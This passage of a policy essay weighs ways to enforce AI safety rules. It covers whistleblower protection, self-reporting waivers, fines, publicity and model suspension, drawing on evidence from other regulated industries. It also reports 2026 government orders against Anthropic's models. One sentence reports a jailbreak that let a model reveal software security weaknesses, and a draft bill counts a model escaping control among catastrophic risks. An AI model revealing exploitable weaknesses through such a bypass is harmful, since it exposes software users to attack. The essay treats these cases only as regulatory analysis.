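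No federal law of this kind covers AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025. It would protect workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no one has broken a law and the danger falls far short of California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or injuries. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026), but the bill offers no reward for the information. AIWI and CARMA (2026), two groups that study whistleblowing and AI risk, want Congress to remove the bill's reference to a "failure to appropriately respond" because the bill doesn't define it.

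The bill had not left committee by June 2026. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, which would also cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues think the amendment gives the protections their best chance of a vote. Covering contractors would matter because outside testers hired by a developer can know as much about a model's failures as the developer's own staff.

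### Does punishing reports teach companies not to look?

A developer that monitors its internal AI systems closely will find more incidents than one that barely monitors them. If every report leads to fines and lawsuits, the careful developer ends up worse off. Suppose monitoring costs $2 million a year and uncovers four incidents, each of which costs $3 million in legal fees and lost business once the developer reports it. A developer that didn't monitor would save $14 million a year until it had a serious incident.

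SB 53 avoids part of this problem because it fines large developers for failing to report an incident, not for having one. But an honest report might reveal that the developer broke its safety framework, and the act doesn't reduce the fine for developers who volunteer that information. Under the EU's AI Act, national authorities setting a fine can consider whether the company reported its own violation, but the act doesn't guarantee any particular reduction.

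Aviation has faced the same difficulty. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a confidential reporting programme and handed it to NASA in 1976 because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes identifying details before it shares what it learns. A pilot who reports within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension if the violation was unintentional, involved no crime or accident, and was the pilot's first in five years. The FAA can still punish a pilot if it learns of deliberate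 misconduct from another source.

A 2001 Danish law gives a rough measure of how much fear of punishment suppresses reports. It made reporting by aviation staff compulsory, confidential and free of punishment, with exceptions such as deliberate sabotage. Staff who failed to report could still face penalties. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the law's first year. Some of that increase probably came from the new duty to report and the publicity around it. The increase doesn't prove that flying became safer, but it gave investigators far more near misses to learn from.

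Still, AI developers should not get quite the same leniency as pilots. Pilots have a strong reason to fix dangers that could kill them, and regulators can check their reports against radar and flight recorders. A developer may profit from the risk it conceals, and few outsiders can check what it reports. Aviation's leniency also mainly protects individuals who make honest mistakes, whereas a company that skips promised tests to release a model sooner has made a business decision.

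A sensible rule for AI would waive fines for unintended incidents that a developer promptly reports and fixes, and keep full penalties for concealment and deliberate violations. It would also fine developers that don't carry out a minimum level of monitoring, so that they don't gain by failing to look for incidents. Developers will find the waiver more credible if the body that receives reports can't freely pass them to the prosecutor. But California's Office of Emergency Services may transmit incident reports to other state agencies, and New York's office must consider sending them to the Attorney General.

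For deployers, the first step would be to reward self-reporting. Colorado lets most first-time violators fix a problem without penalty after they receive a notice, so they have no reason to come forward, and the applicants their software wrongly rejected never find out. The state could waive the penalty only for companies that report a problem themselves and tell the people affected, and charge a modest fine to those that wait for a notice.

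## Fines and loss of reputation

When authorities learn from an inspection, an audit or a tip that a company broke the rules, they usually fine it. Researchers have good evidence that fines reduce violations, but much less on whether a large fine works better than a small one. That is the main question for a legislator choosing between capping fines at $1 million and capping them at 3% of turnover.

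### How one fine affects other companies

*Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied 217 large American pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. The mills had to measure their own water pollution and report it every month, so the data include violations that no inspector saw. The mills reported 423 violations. Regulators inspected the mills 2,132 times but imposed only 24 fines for excess pollution. The fines ranged from $500 to $600,000 and averaged $48,000.

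In the year after a regulator fined one mill, the violation rate across the state fell by about two-thirds. About 2% of mills were in violation in a typical month, so a cut of that size would bring the rate below 1%. The other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill, so nearly all of the effect came from general deterrence. A study of only the fined mill would have missed most of the benefit.

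Shimshack and Ward's explanation is that a mill doesn't know how strict its regulator is and learns by watching what happens to its neighbours. The estimated effect shrank to about 27% in the second year, and that figure could be due to chance. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect, and one more inspection had a far smaller effect than one more fine.

The result probably isn't explained by bad periods ending on their own, because the average fine came more than five months after the violation, while the effects of an unusually bad period at a mill were no longer measurable after about three months. Some mills might also have responded to a fine by hiding their pollution instead of reducing it, which is harder to rule out. Reported compliance was no different when an inspector was on site, but inspectors had to discuss their plans with managers beforehand, so a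 mill could have cleaned up for the visit. The estimate is also large for one based on only 24 fines.

*The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011) reviewed the evidence on pollution and also found that enforcement consistently reduced later violations, both at the plants it targeted and elsewhere. It reduced emissions too. The insurance trade publication Claims Journal reports that a systematic review by Canada's Institute for Work and Health found strong evidence that citations with penalties reduce workplace injuries, but mixed evidence that the threat of an inspection does.

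### Whether a larger fine adds more

Shimshack and Ward also estimated the effect of a fine's size. A fine 1% larger reduced the statewide violation rate by a further 0.11%. If that relationship held over a wider range, doubling a fine would cut violations by only about 7%. Even this estimate is weak evidence of the effect of size, because it treats a year without any fine as a year with a fine of zero and so mostly measures the difference between some fine and none.

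Shimshack describes surveys and interviews in which managers often remembered that a regulator had punished another company but couldn't recall the size of the fine. The same review covers a US rule change that raised the potential fines for hazardous-waste violations by a factor of 10 to 20. Violations at 8,411 facilities fell by about 15%. That is a small response to such a large increase, but a legislature should probably still make such a change if rewriting one line of a statute can reduce violations by 15%.

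American mines provide a closer comparison between larger fines and more inspections. In April 2007 the federal mine safety agency raised its penalties steeply. In the government's example, the average fine at one coal company's mine would have risen from $68 to $586. That October the agency also promised to carry out every inspection the law required, which it had been failing to do. *Regulation Enforcement* (Gmeiner and Gmeiner, 2022) used the gap between the two changes to separate their effects. It found no improvement in safety after the fines rose. Accidents began to fall faster only after inspections increased, and only at mines whose local office had raised its inspection rate by more than the median. The paper estimates that by the end of 2009 the extra inspections had cut accidents at those mines by roughly 40% above ground and 20% below ground.

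The gap lasted only about half a year, which gave mines little time to respond to the fines. The extra inspections also came when fines were already higher, so the study can't show that inspections would have worked with the lower fines. The result for underground mines is less certain than the one for surface mines. In the raw data, accidents fell by 12% at underground mines whose offices hadn't increased inspections and by only 9% at those whose offices had. The estimated benefit depends on adjusting for a decline that was already under way in the first group.

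Gmeiner and Gmeiner also discuss Li (2020), who found that safety did improve after the penalties rose. Li studied the most serious violations in coal mines, for which fines can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. Both results could be right, because a mining company may not notice a fine rising from $68 to $586 but will notice one of $200,000.

OSHA's 2016 increase in maximum fines is only a limited test of whether higher fines deter violations. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the maximum for a serious workplace safety violation rose by about 78%, from $7,000 to $12,471, and the maximum for a wilful or repeated one from $70,000 to $124,709. The increase covered all employers under federal OSHA on the same day, so there is no obvious comparison group. It also only made up for inflation since 1990, which had reduced the old maximum's value by about 44%. Inflation will also reduce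 the value of California's $1 million cap unless the legislature raises it.

Earnhart and Friesen (2023), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, compared the effects of certainty and severity using data on water pollution from American chemical plants. Where both were already fairly high, raising either one reduced pollution, and raising certainty reduced it more. Where both were low, raising either one increased pollution.

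Studies that don't rely on real enforcement have produced different results. Friesen (2009), in a laboratory experiment also called *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, found that raising the penalty deterred people more than an equivalent rise in the chance of punishment. Friesen and Earnhart (2012), in *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment*, gave regulated facilities hypothetical choices and found that they responded equally to both. The field data deserve more weight because people in experiments usually know the exact odds of punishment and managers rarely do, but those data don't settle whether certainty or severity deters more.

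### Privacy fines in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the nearest precedent for the AI Act's fines because it also sets fines as a share of worldwide turnover. Big technology and social media companies received nearly all of the ten largest GDPR fines up to January 2025, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2025).

Cookie banners, the notices that ask a website's visitors to accept tracking, are a good place to look for the effect of these penalties. The law requires refusing to be as easy as accepting. In December 2021 the French privacy regulator sanctioned Google and Meta because their banners had an "accept" button but no "reject" button beside it. Google then changed its banners across the EU, and Meta made similar changes outside France. In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) examined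 archived copies of 11,364 websites in 30 European countries. They report that compliance, measured by the presence of a "reject all" button, rose from about 3% in 2018 to 31% in 2024 and was higher in countries whose regulators had been more active.

This is encouraging, but active regulators also published clearer guidance, and the study can't separate the effects of guidance from those of punishment, or the effects of small fines from those of large ones. One author works for the French regulator. Six years after the GDPR took effect, more than two-thirds of the sites still didn't comply on this measure.

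Many websites buy their banners from specialist suppliers, and Dimova and colleagues found that they barely responded to enforcement. Among the five most widely used suppliers, one had a reject button in its banners on 55% of pages and another on only 13%. Most improvements came from website owners who chose to make them. The same could happen with hiring software. If a state fines only employers, each employer has to discover that its tool's default settings are unlawful, while the seller can leave them unchanged. Fining the seller could lead it to correct the settings for all its customers at once.

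### How large fines fall short

A high maximum fine does little to deter violations if regulators won't use it. Fifteen of the 23 pollution authorities in Shimshack and Ward's study never fined a mill for excess pollution in nine years, although violations occurred in every jurisdiction. In the GDPR's early years, critics said the Irish regulator, which leads most cases against the largest American technology companies, was also reluctant to impose fines.

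Regulators may be reluctant to impose large fines partly because they fear destroying jobs. *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement* (Watson, 2025) compared workplaces that OSHA fined after surprise inspections with similar ones that it inspected but didn't fine. Fines above $100 per worker led to a 1% fall in employment and a 70% rise in the chance of closure. Smaller fines led to 5% more employment and roughly halved the chance of closure, possibly because inspectors had forced managers to make improvements that paid for themselves. The average OSHA fine was only about $5,000, so the cost of fixing the hazard probably did more damage than the fine. Still, regulators have a reason to reduce a fine if they expect it to close a small employer.

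Rich companies can fight fines in court, and regulators may settle for much less than the maximum. Suppose the hypothetical developer offers $100 million and a promise to run its tests, and the regulator accepts rather than spend years litigating a $600 million fine that it might lose. Other developers will then treat $100 million as the real penalty. A developer that saves $50 million by skipping tests would comply only if it expected at least a 50% chance of punishment, compared with 8.3% under the full fine. But the mills responded mainly to recent fines, so a certain $100 million settlement this year might deter other developers more than a possible $600 million fine in five years.

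#### Parent companies and subsidiaries

Limited liability means that a company's owners can lose only what they invested. If a parent company puts a risky business into a subsidiary, courts can usually reach only the subsidiary's assets. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a US Supreme Court ruling that gave parent companies stronger protection from the cost of cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Toxic emissions by the affected subsidiaries rose by 5% to 9%, apparently because they invested less in pollution control, not because they produced more. Shimshack's review includes a simpler comparison of 2,000 chemical plants, in which subsidiaries released more toxic chemicals than other plants. This is weaker evidence than the study of the court ruling because subsidiaries may differ from other plants in many ways.

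This loophole matters for EU fines in the hundreds of millions and for damages after a disaster, but hardly for a $1 million fine, which any large developer's subsidiary could pay. California counts affiliates' revenue towards its $500 million threshold, but that doesn't require the affiliates to pay penalties. A law that relies on very large penalties should specify when the parent company owes them.

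#### Fines that companies treat as prices

A fine can also change how people think about a rule. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes Israeli day-care centres that began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, and the number stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting seem to have decided that they were now paying for a service. Gmeiner and Gmeiner suggest that mine operators might treat small fines the same way, although they have no direct evidence of this.

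The draft that Earnhart and Friesen circulated in 2014 uses this idea to explain why stronger enforcement might backfire. Their model adds a manager's willingness to comply for its own sake. In simplified form:

a company complies if p × F + w ≥ g

The new term, w, is the value, in money, that the manager places on obeying the law. As before, p is the chance of punishment, F is the fine and g is the gain. The model assumes that w falls as the threat of punishment grows.

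Suppose an employer would save $25,000 by not checking its hiring software, but the manager values complying at $30,000. The employer complies without any fine. The state then introduces a $10,000 fine with a 20% chance of punishment, and the manager starts to think of compliance as a business expense and values it at only $15,000. That value plus the expected fine of $2,000 is $17,000, which is less than the $25,000 saving, so the employer stops complying. If the state raises the fine to $100,000, the expected fine becomes $20,000. Even if the manager then values complying at only $10,000, the total is $30,000 and the employer complies again.

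The model fits Earnhart and Friesen's data on 508 large plants, but other explanations may fit too. For example, regulators may have become stricter where they expected pollution to get worse. The risk of destroying goodwill seems greatest for small deployers whose owners want to obey the law. A frontier developer that compares a $1 million fine with the value of an early release already treats the fine as a price, so a larger fine would destroy less goodwill.

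### One press release and 210 inspections

In April 2009 OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275 and immediately issued a press release. The local newspaper ran the story the same day. Until May 2009, each of OSHA's regional offices decided for itself which cases to publicise, and some issued almost no press releases. That month headquarters told them all to announce any inspection that led to penalties above $40,000 in seven regions and $45,000 in the other three. The press releases named the employer, described the violations and went to local newspapers and trade publications.

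In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used the cutoff to measure the effect of publicity. An employer fined $41,000 is much like one fined $39,000, except that OSHA was far more likely to issue a press release about the first. Johnson compared the results of later inspections at other nearby workplaces in the same sector. Since fines just above and just below the cutoff were almost equal, a sudden difference in results at the cutoff should come from the publicity. OSHA hadn't announced the cutoff, so it was hard for employers to aim for a penalty just below it.

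Workplaces within five kilometres of an employer whose violations were publicised had 73% fewer violations, or about 1.7 fewer each. *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that a typical OSHA inspection cuts later violations at the inspected workplace by 48%, which is less than the improvement at these neighbouring workplaces. The effect weakened with distance but extended up to 50 kilometres, and injuries also fell. In a 2022 talk of the same title, Johnson estimated that the improvement across the 50-kilometre area was 75% of what inspecting every workplace would have achieved.

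Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve the same total improvement as a single press release. The number is high because one news story can reach hundreds of managers, while an inspector visits one workplace at a time. The estimate depends on the method, and Johnson's 2017 draft gave a conservative figure of at least 40, which is still a large effect for one press release. Press releases can't replace inspections, though, because OSHA has to inspect a workplace before it has anything to announce.

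Managers may have reacted because a story about a neighbour's penalty convinced them that OSHA was stricter than they had thought, as in the study of paper mills, or because they feared bad publicity themselves. Johnson found that workplaces improved only in areas where unions were strong, whether or not the workplace itself had a union. If managers had feared only OSHA, workplaces in other areas should have improved too. It is more likely that bad publicity helps workers demand safer conditions or higher pay, and that employers improve safety to avoid such publicity.

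Customers may react too. A week after OSHA publicised violations at a flavouring manufacturer, Starbucks stopped buying from it, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. In the same account, a former head of OSHA recalls hearing from company lawyers that their clients feared the press release more than the fine.

Colorado's Attorney General could copy this policy almost for free. A press release about an employer with an unlawful hiring tool, sent to local newspapers and publications for personnel managers, might reach thousands of deployers that the office will never investigate. The effect would probably be weaker than OSHA's, because rejected applicants don't work for the company and have no union to press their case. There are too few frontier developers for one announcement to have the effect of 210 inspections, and they would hear about a penalty against a rival anyway.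 Publicity would influence these developers mainly by affecting their customers, investors and staff.

OSHA publicises penalties as soon as it issues them, before the employer has had a chance to appeal. If the finding turns out to be wrong, the news coverage remains even if a court cancels the fine. Measurements of AI systems are often uncertain, so an AI regulator could reserve immediate publicity for violations that are easy to verify, such as a missing notice or a skipped test.

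### When lost reputation costs more than the fine

Economists estimate reputational losses from share prices. When news of misconduct breaks, they measure how far the company's market value falls and subtract the costs they can identify:

reputational loss = fall in market value − fines and other legal costs

If a company loses $900 million in value and expects to pay $100 million in fines and damages, the reputational loss is $800 million. In cases of accounting fraud, researchers also subtract the amount by which false accounts had inflated the share price. The remainder should reflect investors' expectation that customers will leave, lenders will charge more or partners will demand better terms.

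Companies caught in financial misconduct often lose much more from damage to their reputations than from the fine. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, found that American companies' reputational losses were more than seven times their legal penalties. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied British enforcement and put the reputational loss at nearly nine times the fine.

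*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that violated environmental rules lost roughly as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so little or none of the loss can be attributed to damaged reputation.

The best explanation is that fraud usually harms people who do business with the company, while pollution usually harms people who don't. Cheated investors can sell their shares and cheated customers can go elsewhere, but someone who lives downstream from a paper mill may never have bought anything from it and so has no business to withdraw. Armour and colleagues found that companies suffered reputational losses when they had harmed customers or investors, but not when they had harmed third parties. This comparison is more convincing than one between fraud and pollution because the cases involved the same regulators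 and were studied with the same method.

The rule has exceptions. Shimshack's review describes studies in which poor environmental performance lowered share prices, and the companies whose shares fell went on to release fewer toxic chemicals. Johnson's 2017 draft mentions that BP's sales and margins dropped in the weeks after its 2010 oil spill, which killed 11 workers. Customers evidently do punish companies for harming others when the harm is dramatic enough, but a skipped safety test that hasn't yet hurt anyone is far less dramatic.

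Applied to AI, the pattern suggests that some violations will be costly to a company's reputation while others need a legal penalty.

| Violation | Who is harmed | How they could make the company pay |
|---|---|---|
| A developer hides how often its model makes errors | Businesses that pay for the model | They switch to a rival |
| A developer misleads investors about its safety testing | Investors | They sell their shares, refuse new funding or sue |
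| An employer's hiring tool rejects qualified applicants unfairly | Applicants, who often never find out | They can sue if they learn of it |
| A developer skips tests for help with biological weapons | The general public | They can do very little before a disaster |

Laws can move a violation up this table by giving customers a financial stake in it. In Colorado, for example, employers share liability for discrimination with the sellers of the products they use, so an employer that reads that a product is biased has a financial reason to stop using it. A damaged reputation should therefore hurt the seller more than it would if the bias harmed only applicants.

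Frontier developers also depend on skilled researchers, many of whom could easily move to a competitor, which may give them the kind of bargaining power that unions gave workers in Johnson's study. Watson found that workplaces with high OSHA fines had to pay new staff about 4.4% more. If a developer hired 500 people at an average of $500,000 a year, that premium would cost it $11 million, or 11 times California's maximum fine for one violation. But those workplaces had endangered their own employees. Researchers whose employer endangers strangers might not demand as large a premium, and some may prefer the company that releases models fastest.

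### The fine caps beside developers' revenue and costs

Alphabet, which owns Google, reported revenue of about $350 billion for 2024, or $1 million every minute and a half. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be about $10.5 billion for Alphabet. For Meta, which had revenue of about $165 billion that year, it would be about $4.9 billion.

State fines are also small compared with the cost of building a model. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2024) estimated that the computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million and that Google's Gemini Ultra cost $191 million. California's maximum fine for one violation is about 1.3% of the GPT-4 estimate and 0.5% of the Gemini Ultra estimate. The comparison is rough because both models date from 2023 and the estimates leave out salaries and failed experiments.

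Revenue from an early release may matter more to a developer than the cost of tests. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue earns about $770 million in two weeks. If skipping tests lets it release a model two weeks sooner, and the new model raises revenue by 5%, it gains about $38 million.

The best argument that small fines could work comes from the paper mills. An average fine of $48,000 can't have mattered much to the owner of a large mill, yet violations fell sharply across the state. But most of those violations probably came from careless maintenance or inattention, which a mill could correct cheaply once it had a reason to. Small fines might also reduce late incident reports and missing documents. They are unlikely to stop a developer from skipping tests when that is worth tens of millions of dollars.

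When one mill was fined, the others also learned that they might face larger fines. The largest fine in the study was $600,000. California's Attorney General can't give developers the same warning about a single violation, because they already know the fine can't exceed $1 million. An early, well-publicised case would still show that the office is willing to sue, and it could reveal facts that customers and investors care about. The European Commission has far more room to raise its fines, so frontier developers could learn much more from its first penalty against one of them.

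## Suspending a licence or stopping a model

A state that can fine a large developer no more than $1 million could still deter violations if it also had the power to stop the developer from selling its main model or training its next one.

Governments can interrupt a company's business in four ways. A licensing authority can refuse permission before a product goes on sale. A stop order can suspend a product that customers already use, or halt a training run. Debarment excludes the company from a market or from public contracts.

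| Power | What the company loses | Who else bears the cost | How an authority could check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing permission before release | Sales during the delay | People who would have used the model, but don't yet rely on it | Easily for public releases, with difficulty for use inside the company |
| Suspending a product | Current sales, and some customers for good | Customers who have built their work around it | Easily, because the product stops working |
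| Stopping a training run | Computing time and ground lost to rivals | Few outsiders at first | Only with access to computing records |
| Debarment | All its business with that market or buyer | Buyers who must switch supplier | Easily for public contracts |

### What a stop order adds to the calculation

Suppose a regulator suspends a model until its developer has run the tests it skipped. The developer then pays the fine, pays for the tests after all and loses profit every day in between:

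threshold = g / (F + g + s × T)

As before, g is what the developer saved by skipping the tests and F is the fine. The profit lost per day of suspension is s, and T is the number of days. If the hypothetical developer's main model earns $5 billion a year after running costs, s is about $13.7 million. With a $1 million fine and no suspension, the threshold is 98%. Suspending the model for four days lowers the threshold to 47%, and suspending it for 24 days lowers it to 13%, so the cap on the fine hardly matters once suspension is added.

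Stop orders can also deter companies that couldn't pay a large fine. A start-up with $2 million in the bank can't pay a $50 million penalty, but it may expect to earn far more than that from its product, and a suspension puts those earnings at risk. The threat is weaker against a company that expects to fail anyway.

Licensing also discourages delay. Under fines, a developer gains by handing over its records slowly, but if it can't release a model until a regulator has seen the test results, it has a strong reason to produce them quickly. It could still falsify the results or use the model secretly inside the company, so licensing doesn't remove the need for inspections and backchecks.

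### Penalties too heavy to use

A stop order deters only if the company believes that the authority would issue it:

expected loss = chance of detection × chance that the authority uses the penalty × loss

Suppose permanent revocation would cost the developer $20 billion, but the regulator would be willing to use it in only 1% of the cases it detects. The average loss per detected violation would be $200 million. A 24-day suspension would cost $329 million, and if the regulator would use it in 80% of cases, the average loss would be $263 million, so suspension would deter more than revocation.

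Arthur Andersen's collapse made American prosecutors more wary of the heaviest penalties. In March 2002 the US Department of Justice charged the firm with obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. A jury convicted it in June, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing listed companies. Andersen had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, most of whom had nothing to do with Enron. In 2005 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but the firm had already collapsed. Clients had begun leaving before the trial, so the prosecution may not have been the only cause.

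Andersen's fall left four large accounting firms. In 2005, prosecutors had evidence that one of them, KPMG, had sold illegal tax shelters, but a conviction might have closed the firm and left only three. They chose a deferred prosecution agreement instead, in which prosecutors file charges but drop them later if the company pays, cooperates and reforms. KPMG paid $456 million and stayed in business.

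In 2012 the British bank HSBC admitted failures that had let Mexican drug cartels launder money through it. The bank could have lost its right to operate in the United States if convicted. Instead, it paid $1.9 billion under a deferred prosecution agreement. A congressional staff report later found that senior officials had overruled a recommendation to prosecute, partly because they feared that doing so would harm the financial system.

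Boeing, one of the Pentagon's largest contractors, signed such an agreement in 2021 over two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner that had killed 346 people. Prosecutors said in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement. In March 2025 the government nevertheless chose Boeing to build the Air Force's next fighter jet, and that November a judge dismissed the criminal case at the government's request.

The pattern seems to hold more widely. Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk (1999) found in *Defense Procurement Fraud, Penalties, and Contractor Influence* that the largest defence contractors lost less of their market value than smaller ones when fraud investigations became public. Investors apparently didn't expect the Pentagon to give up its main suppliers.

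Prosecutors may have generalised too much from Andersen's collapse, though. In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), the legal scholar Gabriel Markoff looked for listed companies that had failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010, and found none. Auditors are also unusually fragile because their business depends almost entirely on their reputation. But Markoff's finding is only partly reassuring, since prosecutors probably avoided charging the companies they expected to collapse.

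### Shutdowns that regulators do use

The worst polluters in Gujarat routinely faced closures of about 24 days. Duflo and colleagues report that 3% of plants closed more than once during the two-year experiment, and one closed five times. Water and electricity could stay off until the plant had made progress, often by installing pollution equipment. For an extreme polluter late in a case, regulation cost an average of about $23,000, or roughly a month's profit. Two-thirds of that came from penalties such as closure.

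Plants were most likely to comply when the regulator cited them for an extreme reading, which is when closure was a real possibility. This is evidence that the threat of closure changed behaviour, but it isn't conclusive, because plants with extreme pollution may also have cheaper ways to reduce it. The first four closures evidently did little to deter further violations at the plant that closed five times.

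The same regulator could also have sought criminal penalties against polluters in court. It never did so in the data, because documenting a violation to the legal standard was burdensome and cases took years. Instead, it used the penalty it could impose and lift on its own.

American nuclear regulators have shown that a long shutdown is possible when a danger is obvious enough. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom power station in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. Other power stations could supply the missing electricity. The first reactor restarted about two years later, after the owner had replaced managers and retrained staff.

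In aviation, the US was slow to act against its own manufacturer. China and the EU grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did in March 2019. The American grounding lasted 20 months, until Boeing had redesigned the software involved in two crashes. When a panel blew off another 737 MAX in January 2024, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft for less than three weeks, but it also capped Boeing's production of the plane at 38 a month until October 2025.

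The Federal Reserve did something similar to Wells Fargo, whose staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. From February 2018 to June 2025, it barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. Closing one of the largest American banks was not a realistic option, but the Federal Reserve could limit its growth, which shareholders noticed far more than customers did.

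These histories of single companies show which orders regulators are willing to maintain, but not how each company would have behaved without the order. An AI regulator could copy the limits on growth by refusing a developer permission to train or release its next model while leaving its current models in service. Customers could keep using those models, but the developer would lose ground to its rivals, which it fears.

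Short, reversible suspensions also limit the damage from mistakes. If a noisy test wrongly indicates that a model is dangerous, a regulator can lift a two-week suspension, but no court could restore Andersen for its employees after it collapsed. Permanent revocation is still useful against a company that keeps breaking the rules after several suspensions, but it is a poor response to a first violation.

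### The US government stops two models

On June 12, 2026, the US Department of Commerce barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone to make sure it complied. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), citing a person close to the company, reports that it had 90 minutes to do so. Researchers at Amazon had found a possible "jailbreak", a way to get around a model's safeguards, that let Fable reveal security weaknesses in software.

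Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow and argued that other public models could find the same weaknesses without one. It added that applying the same standard to all frontier developers would essentially halt their new releases. A senior official quoted in Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) blamed the company's reaction to the government's concerns.

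The government lifted the order on June 30. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) says that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the option of reimposing the restrictions if the company broke these commitments.

So a government can stop a leading AI model, even one with very many users. It probably helped that Anthropic's older models stayed available and that rivals sold good substitutes. The Commerce Department also didn't need to ask a court first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies a 2018 export law as the most likely legal basis for the order. That law lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence. Officials had often used this power for chip sales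 to China, but never this broadly.

But the order was badly designed as a deterrent. The government didn't publish it, and Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. A developer can't lower its risk of a stop order if it doesn't know what conduct leads to one, but it can try to keep officials happy. In the same month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't "optimal". The order against Anthropic may have made OpenAI more willing to agree, but the timing alone doesn't prove that.

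Anthropic had already experienced something close to debarment. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" after it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. In August a federal judge ruled that the government had acted illegally (Huamani 2026, *Judge*). The judge found that the government wanted to "make a public example" of Anthropic for criticising it and had no articulable basis for fearing sabotage.

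The ruling didn't restore the lost business. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reports that the Pentagon doesn't have to keep using Anthropic's technology and had completed about two-thirds of its move to other systems by June. In a separate case, an appeals court declined to suspend the restrictions while it considered them. A Pentagon official said after the August ruling that the label still applied, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

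Debarment was easy to use here because OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon within hours. But according to the judge, it punished a company for its opinions. It also did nothing to make a model safer. If officials can stop a business for any reason they like, companies will learn to agree with them to avoid being stopped.

### Proposals for a power to block models

Licensing frontier AI became a prominent idea in 2023, when Altman told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to take licences away. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) set out the case in more detail. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse after release, and models can spread quickly. All three are reasons to check a model before release, since nobody can recall one that thousands of people have copied.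 The paper presented licensing as one option, alongside a supervisory authority that could punish violations, and warned that rules could be too strict as well as too slow.

None of the three US state laws on frontier models created such a system. In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a federal power to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, but also warned against regulatory power that is too broad.

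#### The leaked bill

Four months later, a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress leaked. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would also have to meet the threshold for deaths or damage in California's SB 53, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court.

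Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or independent evaluators. It would have to weigh how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from not blocking it.

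After the Pentagon dispute and the June order, Anthropic understandably wants a judge involved. Hashim makes the same point more harshly, describing the draft as the work of a company focused on protecting itself. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company would like to see in law (quoted at length in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

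The bigger flaw is the requirement to prove an imminent catastrophe. If a developer skips its tests for biological weapons, the government may have no way to show how dangerous the model is, because those tests would have provided the evidence. Worse testing would therefore make a developer safer from a blocking order. American courts can act much faster than the courts that Gujarat's regulator avoided, but that wouldn't help a department that has no evidence to present.

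A better law would let the department stop a model for up to two weeks on its own authority, if it published its reasons and the rule it was applying. The department would need a court's approval to extend the stop. Failing to run required tests would be sufficient grounds for a stop, and running them would end it. This would protect a developer from a politically motivated stop without letting it benefit from not knowing what the tests would show.

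#### Limits on training

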